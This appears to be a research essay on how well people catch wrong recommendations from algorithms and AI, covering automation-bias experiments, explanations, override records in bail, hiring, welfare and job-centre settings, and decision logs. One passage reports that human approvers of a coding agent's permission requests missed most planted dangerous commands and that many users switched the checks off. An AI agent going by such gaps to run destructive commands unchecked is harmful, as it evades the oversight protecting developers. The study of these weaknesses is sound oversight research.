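Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a false suggestion. The study measured how people respond to what they take to be a machine's advice, and its figures don't apply directly to hospitals. Because 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, the readers may have been more suspicious than they would be of software that is rarely wrong.

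People outside medicine show the same tendency. Researchers studying "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an algorithm's judgement as their own, tested 1,372 participants in more than 9,500 trials. Participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to a report quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. The first experiment used seven logic puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, according to PsyPost, so participants could have checked the AI's answers just by thinking harder. A loan officer who has to find a payslip in another system must do more work to check a recommendation, but also has more reason to care about the result.

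### Why better joint results do not show independence

Whether the final diagnosis is right is a different question from whether reviewers catch the software's errors, though a hospital may reasonably care more about the first. Gaube and colleagues describe three things oversight can achieve, each more demanding than the last. A person can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. Comparing staff who use the software with staff who don't tests none of these directly.

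Suppose a bank's officers are right in 750 of 1,000 cases on their own and the software is right in 900. Officers who click "accept" on every file will also be right in 900 cases. The bank can truthfully report that its officers make 150 fewer mistakes with the software, although the officers no longer contribute anything.

Reviewers can also fail to use correct recommendations. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 doctors access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors. The doctors who had access to it evidently did not copy its answers, and they were a good deal less accurate than if they had.

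In research from before 2025, people working with software commonly did worse than the better of the two alone. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had members of the public predict outcomes in pretrial release and lending, and people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The systems in these studies are old now, but the comparison is still the right one because it measures what the person adds to the software as well as what the software adds to the person.

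The most impressive result from people and AI working together comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though the difference was not statistically significant. This trial is far better evidence for a woman deciding whether to attend screening than any test with simulated suggestions.

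The trial's overall figure does not show how often the radiologists corrected the software. The software helped to decide whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and it marked suspicious areas for them, so the trial compared two ways of organising the whole service. For example, two hospitals could each have 1,000 cancers, of which the software flags 780. At the first, the radiologists accept all 780 flags and find 25 of the cancers that the software missed. At the second, they wrongly dismiss 100 of the flags but find 125 of the missed cancers. Both hospitals would detect 805 cancers, or 80.5%.

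The radiologists at the first hospital catch about 11% of the software's misses, and those at the second catch about 57%. Patients fare equally well for as long as the software stays the same. If an update made it miss a further 100 cancers, and the radiologists went on catching the same shares, the first hospital would lose about 89 of them and the second about 30. (The second hospital's total would fall less in any case, since its radiologists already dismissed some of the flags.)

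An organisation that tracks only accuracy can also miss a change in how people decide. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants without recommendations kept a conservative threshold for answering yes. Designs built around a recommendation lowered that threshold, but performance stayed constant.

### Judging first, or seeing no recommendation at all

Experiments offer some indirect support for blind-first review. Time (2026) describes research in which people who had enough time did worse when they used AI early in a task. They remembered less, narrowed their thinking too soon and anchored on the model's first framing. When they used AI later, after thinking the issue through, they engaged more deeply with opposing views.

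This result is encouraging, but it concerns the quality of people's thinking on a task, and the rate at which they catch wrong recommendations would be more relevant. The benefit also appeared when people had enough time, which a loan officer with 90 seconds per file does not have.

Some researchers have removed the recommendation altogether. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested software that lists evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the user. Decisions did not improve significantly, and participants engaged little with the evidence even without a recommendation to rely on.

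### Explanations

Explanations have been tested more than any other remedy, with conflicting results. The clearest warning comes from *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), which reports a field experiment by researchers at Harvard Business School, the University of Washington and MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. In the experiment, 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 real proposals from a health equity competition. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: no AI help, pass-or-fail recommendations from the language model GPT-4, and the same recommendations with written reasons.

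Evaluators with AI assistance were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those without it. Written reasons made no difference when the model recommended rejection on a factual criterion. On matters of judgement, evaluators followed the model 12 percentage points more often when its recommendation included written reasons, and experts were as susceptible as non-experts.

Following advice more often is fine if the advice is better than the evaluators' own judgement. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later version of the study with 3,002 screening decisions, reports that both groups with AI outperformed people working alone, but that adding reasons did not improve quality over bare recommendations. In the newest version, according to Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, recommendations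 alone improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. The reasons led evaluators to reject more good proposals and to make fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects bad advice.

The versions disagree about whether people who saw reasons did better than people without AI, but they agree that adding reasons to the recommendations increased compliance without improving decisions. The study judged decisions against the verdict of an independent expert panel, so a "wrong" recommendation is one the panel disagreed with. Nobody yet knows which of the 48 ventures would have succeeded.

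In the same experiment, Lane and colleagues tracked mouse movements and found that evaluators who clicked more on factual reasons for rejection were more likely to override the model's advice, especially when it came with an explanation. Closer reading may have exposed mistakes, but it is equally possible that evaluators who already doubted the model looked for grounds to reject its advice.

Radiologists have gained more from explanations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a randomised experiment in which 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 real cases with different forms of explanation. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most. A list of alternative diagnoses made them more likely to follow incorrect advice. One plausible reason radiologists gained more than the evaluators of the proposals is that a radiologist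 can check each step against the scan, while an evaluator has no comparable evidence for checking a fluent opinion about a venture's promise. Similarly, an officer reviewing the nurse's loan can check "income below threshold" but not "profile suggests limited stability".

Explanations may also help reviewers judge how likely they are to be right. DHInsights describes a study in which a language model's explanations did not significantly raise doctors' accuracy beyond that of the prediction alone, but the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better. That could be useful in a hospital where an unsure doctor can ask a colleague, but of little use to a caseworker who has to close the file alone.

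Inspecting a model is different from reading prose written by a language model. According to MIT Sloan, staff at a large fashion company were more likely to accept advice from a model they could not interpret, and seeing how a model worked made them less likely to accept its advice. Lower acceptance is useful only when the advice is bad. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports another experiment, in which explanations that addressed fairness made people's parole decisions fairer. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the explanations to control how biased they were, and they acknowledge that this limits how far the finding applies to real systems.

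All of these results assume that people read the explanation. Rand (2026) reports an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers on real requests for $10,000 loans. They could find out why the software rated one borrower as riskier than another, and the explanation might have revealed that race or gender played a part. Many chose not to look. They were most likely to skip the explanation when their bonus depended on repayment, and a bank might use a similar incentive to reward careful lending.

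### Forced reasons, training and warnings

Reviewers can be required to write their own reasons, rather than having the software explain its recommendations to them. None of the trials described here tested this requirement. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend a mechanism for justifying overrides, but they did not test one. A good test would compare reviewers who never give reasons, those who give them only for overrides and those who give them for every decision, and would count false alarms as well as wrong recommendations caught. Where the software already supplies written reasons, a reviewer can also meet the requirement by pasting them in without thinking.

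The evidence on training is somewhat better, though most of it is discouraging. Wrong advice made the doctors in Pakistan perform worse despite their 20-hour course. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse. But it shows that a hospital can't treat a certificate in AI literacy as proof that its doctors will catch errors.

Training on a system's known failures is more specific. For example, loan officers would practise on files where their own bank's model had misread a period abroad. The mammography experiment did almost the opposite, since its readers started with ten correct suggestions in a row. Repeating it with failures among the first ten would be an inexpensive and informative test. After describing the original experiment, the EDPS recommended training users on the software's strengths and weaknesses and showing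 them its confidence level, but that recommendation is not evidence that either measure works.

A warning at the moment of decision can improve reviewers' performance. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was deliberately wrong in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

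The traffic light's colour was based on the average rating from three language models from different families. Doctors may have examined the doubtful cases more closely, as the researchers intended, or they may have just trusted green and distrusted red, replacing one machine's judgement with another's. The score cannot distinguish between these two responses. A trial in which the light is sometimes wrong could, and it would also show what happens when all the models make the same mistake. The interval is also wide, so the true benefit may be quite small.

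### Lighter workloads

None of these experiments varied the number of cases per hour, so they don't show whether giving reviewers fewer files would help them catch wrong recommendations. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes for each case, much longer than many reviewers get, and wrong advice still did harm. Interim results from the Swedish trial showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload because the service needed fewer readings. The trial did not test whether radiologists with fewer scans to read catch more of the software's mistakes.

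Extra time helps reviewers catch errors only if they spend it checking. Knowledge at Wharton describes research on the cost of keeping them checking. When errors are rare, reviewers spend nearly all their effort confirming correct outputs, so an employer has to pay more and more for consistent attention as the software improves. The researchers conclude that a rational manager might prefer less reliable software because it keeps people engaged. If a bank halves its officers' caseload but gives them no reason to look for errors, they may take longer breaks and catch the same share of errors as before. This is an economic argument, though, and an experiment with real caseloads could prove it wrong.

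### Planted images in airport baggage screening

Airports do something close to seeded-error testing during ordinary work. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it presses a button, and a message explains that the threat was artificial. A message also appears if the screener misses it. The airport can therefore measure how often screeners catch the inserted threats, and the screeners get the prompt feedback that the bankers and recruiters in the JRC's interviews said they lacked.

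Planted threat images measure screeners' performance under more realistic conditions than a laboratory test, because screeners don't know which bag contains the test and have a queue of passengers waiting. It is harder to establish whether the images improve screening. Scores may rise because screeners have become more vigilant, or only because they remember the artificial images, and real bombs are too rare to show which explanation is right. Planted threats measure only misses, so an airport has to check separately how often screeners stop harmless bags.

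Testing loan officers this way would take more work than adding a knife to a baggage image. A screener searches the image directly, whereas a loan officer starts from a recommendation, so the bank would have to plant a plausible application and attach a wrong recommendation to it. The payslip, credit file and address history would all have to agree, perhaps across several computer systems. This seems feasible for a bank but harder for a hospital, because a fictional patient cannot be physically present.

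### Staff under quotas

Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours, and their participants knew they were being studied. A caseworker may use the same software every day for three years. After a long run of correct flags, the caseworker could stop checking them, or might notice a weakness that no newcomer would spot in six test cases. Short experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

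These experiments also leave out the burden of disagreeing. The doctors in Pakistan could reject ChatGPT's diagnosis without delaying another patient or answering to a superior. Suppose a benefits office expects 40 decisions a day and an override takes twenty minutes longer than an acceptance. Three overrides would take the caseworker an extra hour. A caseworker who would catch 60% of errors in training may act on far fewer by the end of the month, because the quota makes them less willing to object, even though they can still detect errors as well as before.

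Chan's lending experiment gives some reason to expect such effects, since changing what participants earned from the decision changed how willing they were to look at an explanation. But they were only acting as lending officers, and they risked a bonus, whereas a real officer might risk a job. Pressure at work also doesn't always lead people to accept the software's recommendation. An officer with sales targets might override refusals too readily, and a radiologist who fears missing a cancer might recall too many women. An organisation that wants to know how often its own staff catch wrong recommendations therefore has to plant some on ordinary working days, with the usual quota in force.

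## What override records from working systems show

Override records come from people doing their ordinary jobs, with the quotas, supervisors and habits that most experiments leave out. They show how often reviewers depart from the software, but seldom whether the reviewers were right. A few research teams have been able to judge this, with conflicting results. Most bail judges in one American city made worse decisions when they overrode the software, but child-welfare workers in two American counties probably made better ones.

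### Almost no overrides in Polish job centres

In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three "profiles" with a questionnaire of 24 questions. The computer filled in eight answers from existing records, such as age, sex and length of unemployment. A counsellor asked the rest and chose each answer from a fixed list, and the software then calculated a profile. About a third of the unemployed were assigned the third profile, which excluded them from most forms of help. Counsellors could change a profile if they thought it was wrong.

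Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry figures showing that counsellors changed only 0.58% of classifications, or about one in 170. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had used the option at least once, so many of them knew how to override a classification but usually chose not to.

An override required a written justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a highlighted warning that the system registered every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives lack of time as the main reason for the low override rate, and adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. Counsellors did have little time. In 2014 each had an average of 234 unemployed people to look after, and in 2015, 69% of interviews lasted four minutes or less, which left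 at most 15 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask.

Counsellors were accepting more than 99% of the profiling results, but they don't seem to have done so out of respect for the software. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work.

The 0.58% figure also understates counsellors' influence, because they supplied most of the software's inputs. The list of 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work did not include homelessness, so some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" for a homeless person instead. Some made sure the person ended up in the third profile, whatever the automatic scoring produced. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the list of answers from interviewees, who therefore could not correct a wrong one, and nobody could appeal against a profile.

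An override rate normally sets an upper limit on how many of the software's errors reviewers corrected. That limit doesn't hold when the reviewer also enters the data. A counsellor who expects a bad result can avoid it by picking a different answer, and the record will show that the counsellor accepted the recommendation. Nobody knows how often this happened. It gave counsellors some independence from the software, but no supervisor, court or job seeker could check how they used it.

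In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the tool used. The government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

### Hospital alerts and coding agents

A high override rate can also be a sign of inattention. Hospital prescribing software interrupts doctors with warnings about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and doctors dismiss most of them. Many concern risks the doctor already knows about or considers trivial, so dismissing them becomes a habit, and the doctor may dismiss a serious one too. An override rate near 100% can therefore come from a doctor who rejects every alert unread, just as a rate of zero can come from a counsellor who accepts every profile unread.

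A count of dismissed alerts can also make doctors look more careless than they are. A doctor might dismiss a warning about kidney damage but then order a blood test or lower the dose. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a proposal for training clinical software on doctors' overrides, recommends linking each rejected recommendation to what the clinician did next for the same patient. Poland's typed justifications took more than ten seconds, which the paper warns is already too long to spend filling in a form for each recommendation when a system makes dozens an hour.

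The most recent figures come from coding agents, which are AI systems that write programs and run commands on a developer's computer. Many of them ask for permission before each step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so a 3% rejection rate could in principle be right.

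A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers rejected only 6 that the check had let through.

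Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the automated check as the default, so it had an interest in reporting a low catch rate for people. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, and a developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. The figures cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how many harmless ones the testers or the automated check would have blocked. Even so, the 13.6% catch rate is so low that, after moderate corrections for these problems, most of the dangerous commands would still go undetected.

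The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop is consistent with approval becoming a reflex, but part of it may arise because people who click quickly get through more requests and so are overrepresented late in sessions.

Approval figures also leave out users who are no longer asked for approval. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

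The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), a study based on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, helps to explain the contrast. The developers set limits for the agent in advance, worked out a plan with it and reviewed the finished code, but they rarely watched it while it worked. Several said that working on the plan saved them from repairs later. Some of the rejections were therefore probably attempts to improve a reasonable plan, not responses to a mistake.

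The developers also described how they coped with more code than they could read. They assumed the agent had followed the plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One had shipped a feature in a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. Another read and approved every line of code going into a larger system, and a third was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

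This looks like a sensible way to ration attention, but a developer who has approved a good plan has a reason to stop reading, and the agent can still run a destructive command while carrying it out. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, whereas agents now often work unattended for hours. The interviews show which shortcuts exist but not how common they are.

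### The outcome that nobody sees

None of these rates shows whether the people who overrode the software were right. To check, an organisation needs to know what happened afterwards, and it usually has that information for only some cases. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial will never learn whether that person would have come back to court if released. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, because the outcome that would label a decision right or wrong exists only for the cases the decision-maker selected.

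Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, from October 2016 to March 2020. The software added up points for facts such as age and earlier arrests, and recommended either release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, which comes to 18% overall. The table divides the cases by what the software recommended and what the judge did. (The shares are calculated from rounded figures, so the two kinds of override add up to slightly more than 18%.)

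| Software recommended | Judge decided | Share of cases | Can anyone see how the defendant behaved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 74% | Yes |
| Release | Detain | 10% | No |
| Detain | Release | 9% | Yes |
| Detain | Detain | 7% | No |

More than half of the overrides were detentions, for which the records contain no outcome. Defendants whom judges released against the software's recommendation got into trouble more often than those whom judges released in line with it, by 14.8 percentage points. This difference suggests that the software could tell higher risks from lower ones. It does not show that the releases were mistakes, because even a perfect judge would probably see more trouble in a group with higher risk scores.

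The behavior of released defendants also cannot show how the detained ones would have behaved, because judges chose whom to release, and those they released had fewer earlier arrests and convictions than people who stayed in jail on the same recommendation. Without assumptions about how detained defendants would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the software could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

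### Judges and hiring managers who did worse than the software

Angelova and colleagues avoided the problem by using the judges' shift schedule. Because judges worked in shifts, defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random. Different judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released many more of them than others did.

The method compares each judge with the software at the same release rate. Take a judge who releases 80% of defendants, and suppose that 18% of those released miss court or face a new arrest. The software could also have released 80%, starting with the lowest scores. Some of the people on its list stayed in jail under this judge, but other judges released almost everyone with such scores. If judges who released 90% of the low-scoring group saw misconduct in 14% of cases, and judges who released 95% saw it in 14.5%, then extending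 the line to 100% gives 15%. The first judge's discretion would have added 3 percentage points:

effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − software's misconduct rate at the same release rate

A judge who ranks defendants in the same order as the software scores zero, even if the judge is stricter or more lenient. The measure therefore separates skill at choosing whom to release from a preference for releasing more people.

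With the real data, judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the software, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. The remaining 10% beat the software on both accuracy and fairness.

The better and worse judges overrode the software about equally often, so an override rate would not have distinguished them. They also overrode it at similar scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They differed in how they used facts that the score left out. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings from pretrial officers. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant was accused of a serious violent crime while on release. In the researchers' survey, the worse judges attached more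 importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and money.

These results depend on the line continuing as expected up to 100%, which seems reasonable because many judges were already close to that point. The results also depend on that city's bail law, which allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Few decisions about people have a single aim that researchers can measure so directly.

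Hiring managers also did badly in *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), an older study that used a different method. It used records from 15 firms that hired people for simple service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. Applicants took an online test that rated them green, yellow or red, but managers could hire anyone they liked. After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer. This was valuable to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training.

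The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went without a job. With four greens, four yellows and two reds, a manager who hires two greens and one yellow has passed over two greens for the yellow, which makes two exceptions. The most that anyone could make with three hires from that pool is 18, so the exception rate is 2/18, or 11%. The average was 22%. (It would be wrong to set this beside Poland's 0.58%, which is a share of all recommendations.)

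Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with job stays about 6% shorter. If managers had overridden the test only when they had information it didn't capture, more exceptions should have gone with longer stays.

A firm cannot observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, but some applicants whom a manager passed over were hired by the same firm in a later month. Hoffman and colleagues compared how long these applicants stayed with how long the people hired ahead of them stayed. Green applicants who had been passed over for yellow ones stayed about 4% longer, but that difference is too uncertain to rely on. The differences were clearer for applicants passed over for red ones, with green applicants staying about 14% longer than the red applicants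 and yellow applicants about 12% longer.

The records show who started work but not who received an offer, so a manager who hired a yellow because every green had declined would appear to have overruled the test. The result held in pools with enough greens to fill every vacancy, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Managers might also have accepted shorter service to get better workers, but exceptions brought no visible gain in output per hour at the firms that measured it.

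### Child-welfare workers who corrected the software

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a risk score for calls to its child-abuse hotline. Two models estimated how likely each child was to enter care or to be the subject of another call, and the worker screening the call saw the family's highest result as a number from 1 to 20. If the score for entering care reached 18, the system marked an investigation as mandatory, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

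The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zero when they should have found a record, so workers had seen wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares recalculated scores with the ones on the workers' screens. The fault had put wrong recommendations into real cases of suspected child abuse, which no agency could ethically do on purpose. The comparison also avoided the selective-labels problem, because the recalculated scores showed which recommendations were wrong without requiring knowledge of what would have happened to each child.

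Workers coped well with scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator to almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the displayed one, compared with around 30% of the rest. The results supported their decisions, as more than half of the investigated families with an understated score went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

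They did less well with scores that were too high. Workers investigated 66% of all the families whom the screen marked as mandatory, and 57% of those who had the mark only because of the fault. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong marks and 34% of the marks overall. They could tell the difference to some extent, but most of the wrong marks still led to an investigation. (De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study in Maryland with a similar asymmetry in reverse: judges discounted sentencing recommendations that were too harsh by mistake, but tended to accept mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.)

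A "wrong" score here is one that differed from what the model should have produced. Such a score was not always wrong about the child, and most of the errors were small. The workers also had advantages that many reviewers lack. They had heard or read about the call, they could find the correct history in the county's records, and they had learned the job before any score existed. Staff who have always had a score might do worse.

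The workers also may not have noticed the fault. A worker who reads an alarming report and sends an investigator despite a low score can correct an error without knowing there was one. Even if every override was right, the county could keep running faulty software unless somebody looked at the overrides together and asked why workers were ignoring so many low scores.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in another American county that gives stronger evidence that staff can add something to a score. Teams of about five social workers could consult a risk score for a random selection of reported families, in a total sample of 4,681. They were free to ignore the score but consulted it in at least 73% of decisions. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall.

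This trial is informative because it measured outcomes in hospital records, which include children whether or not anyone investigated their families. The researchers could therefore see what followed from both decisions. Bail records don't allow the same comparison, because a defendant in jail has no chance to miss court.

The teams improved without following the score more closely, and they investigated no more high-scoring children than before. Notes of their discussions suggest that because the score saved them from searching through a family's history, they could pay more attention to recent changes. The score predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care, and the teams also seem to have considered whether an investigation would help. For example, a family that social workers already visit every week might have a very high score but gain nothing from another visit.

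Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the software would have done alone, and that forcing them to investigate every family scoring above a threshold would not have helped. Both estimates are less certain than the fall in injuries, because law and practice ruled out a group of families for whom the software decided everything, so the researchers had to construct one from the data.

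### Bail recommendations in Kentucky, and overrides that differ by race

Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared Kentucky court cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they did not. Adding the recommendation changed judges' decisions even when the software's prediction of risk stayed the same (McKay, *Who decides?*, 2025). In borderline cases, a recommendation for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%.

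Albright argues that the recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the recommendation only if they followed it. This is the opposite of Elish's moral crumple zone, since here the software protects the person from blame. Judges may therefore follow a recommendation without believing it. The study avoids the selective-labels problem by testing only whether recommendations change decisions, so it cannot show whether the additional leniency was wise.

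The influence of such a tool may not last. An earlier study of Kentucky by the economist Megan Stevenson found that the effect of risk scores on bail decisions faded as judges returned to their old habits. An organisation that measures overrides only in the first months after installing a tool could therefore misjudge how its staff will use it later.

Overrides can also treat groups differently when the recommendations do not. Albright (2019), as summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more closely. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention after the tool was introduced. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, similarly reports that in sentencing research, race, age, marital status and employment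 predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's advice.

In child welfare the effect seems to have run in the other direction. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research finding that the Allegheny tool's own decisions would have been racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding it. In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk Black children, although Black children made up only 4% of the sample. This evidence doesn't support a general rule about whether discretion makes decisions fairer. An overall override rate of 18% could hide any of these patterns. A court or bank can find out, at least in part, how discretion works among its own reviewers by counting overrides separately for each group and for harsher and more lenient departures.

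### Whether to limit discretion

If nine judges in ten choose worse than the software when they override it, some people suffer crimes that a better choice would have prevented, and some low-risk defendants sit in jail in place of riskier ones. Angelova and colleagues conclude that automating release decisions in the city they studied could substantially reduce misconduct without detaining more people. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms could limit discretion for managers who make many exceptions, or tie managers' pay more closely to how their hires turn out. A less drastic rule might cap the number of overrides or, as Allegheny County did, require a supervisor's approval.

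Defenders of discretion reply that reviewers have information the software lacks and pursue aims other than the outcome it predicts. The trial in child protection supports both points. A social worker may know that a violent partner has just moved back in, and may also consider whether a visit will do any good, which a forecast of foster care doesn't cover. An evaluation that measured only how well the teams in the trial predicted foster care might have made them look like poor users of a good tool.

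The reply has less force in the bail study. The judges had a single lawful aim, the researchers measured it, and the results held when they analysed different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants separately. The judges had extra information, but most used it badly. On this evidence, an organisation that wants to keep full discretion should be able to name the information or aim that its software lacks, and then check whether its reviewers' overrides reflect it. Saying that people bring context is not enough, because the weaker judges had the same context as the stronger ones.

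Restricting only the weaker reviewers would require knowing who they are. With an average of about 600 cases per judge, the bail researchers could estimate what share of judges did worse than the software, but generally could not reliably identify which ones. A bank with thirty loan officers and a few hundred overrides would have even less to go on. Hoffman and colleagues add that limits on overrides could demoralise managers and silence the few with valuable knowledge, and that managers' judgement may be more useful in jobs more complex than the ones they studied.

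Limits on discretion also depend on the software continuing to work as it did in testing. In Allegheny County, the need for a supervisor's approval made it harder to reject a mandatory investigation, even for families flagged only because of a fault. Forbidding overrides altogether would at least be more honest than keeping a reviewer who is not allowed to disagree, but the organisation could no longer say that a person decides. In Europe, it would therefore take on the legal duties that come with a solely automated decision.

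The scoring tools in these studies were all simple by today's standards: points tables, a traffic-light test and statistical models that produced a number from 1 to 20. Most of the data are from before 2021. Newer software may be right more often, which would make a careless override more harmful. It may also give fluent reasons for its recommendations, and in the experiments with venture proposals, such reasons made people less likely to reject bad advice. The planted-command test suggests that people who approve a modern agent's actions err mainly by accepting too much, so limiting their overrides would not help.

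Outside pressure does not seem to improve overrides either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual rate soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

Telling reviewers how their decisions turned out seems more promising. The hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they had hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. But feedback has the selective-labels problem too. A judge who receives a report on every released defendant will learn which releases went wrong but not which detentions were unnecessary. The judge will probably respond by detaining more people, whether or not the software recommends it.

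## What decision logs can and cannot prove

Organisations keep decision logs because override counts reveal little about how a reviewer reached any one decision. A detailed log can often show that no proper review took place, for instance by recording a decision made before the reviewer opened the file, but it is much weaker evidence that a proper review did take place.

### One claim, two entries

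Suppose a householder claims £6,400 from an insurer for water damage. The policy covers burst pipes but not slow leaks. The insurer's software recommends refusal, and a claims handler makes the decision on 12 May 2026. The insurer uses blind-first review, so the handler records a judgement before seeing the recommendation. A full log entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and reviewer | Claim 20871, handler 31 |
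| Model and version | Claims model 4.2, refusal threshold 70% |
| Inputs | Claim form, nine photographs, plumber's report, policy terms (copies stored) |
| Opened by the handler | Claim form at 10:02, plumber's report at 10:04, photographs 1 to 4 at 10:07 |
| Judgement beforehand | Pay, burst pipe, 10:09 |
| Recommendation | Refuse, slow leak, shown at 10:09 |
| Confidence shown | 87% |
| Final decision | Refuse, 10:11 |
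| Reason | Code 14, "gradual damage" |

A less careful insurer might record only "12 May 2026, claim 20871, approved". If the householder complains six months later, someone has to work out what happened.

| Question in November | From the full entry | From "approved" |
|---|---|---|
| Did the insurer accept the claim? | No | Unclear, because the handler may have approved the claim or the recommendation to refuse it |
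| What did the software recommend, and which version was it? | Refusal, version 4.2 | Unknown |
| Did the handler open the plumber's report? | Yes | Unknown |
| Did the handler disagree with the software at first? | Yes | Unknown |
| Did the handler look at the file again before switching? | Not on screen | Unknown |
| Why did the handler switch? | Unknown, apart from a code | Unknown |
| Was the refusal correct? | Unknown, but an expert can reassess the stored documents | Unknown |

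The full entry shows that the handler read the plumber's report, decided to pay, saw "refuse, 87%" and refused two minutes later without opening anything again. This is awkward for the insurer because it looks as if the handler deferred to the software. But the recommendation may have reminded the handler of a line in the report about old corrosion, and the entry would look the same. The insurer can still use the entry to decide which claim to reopen and what to ask the handler.

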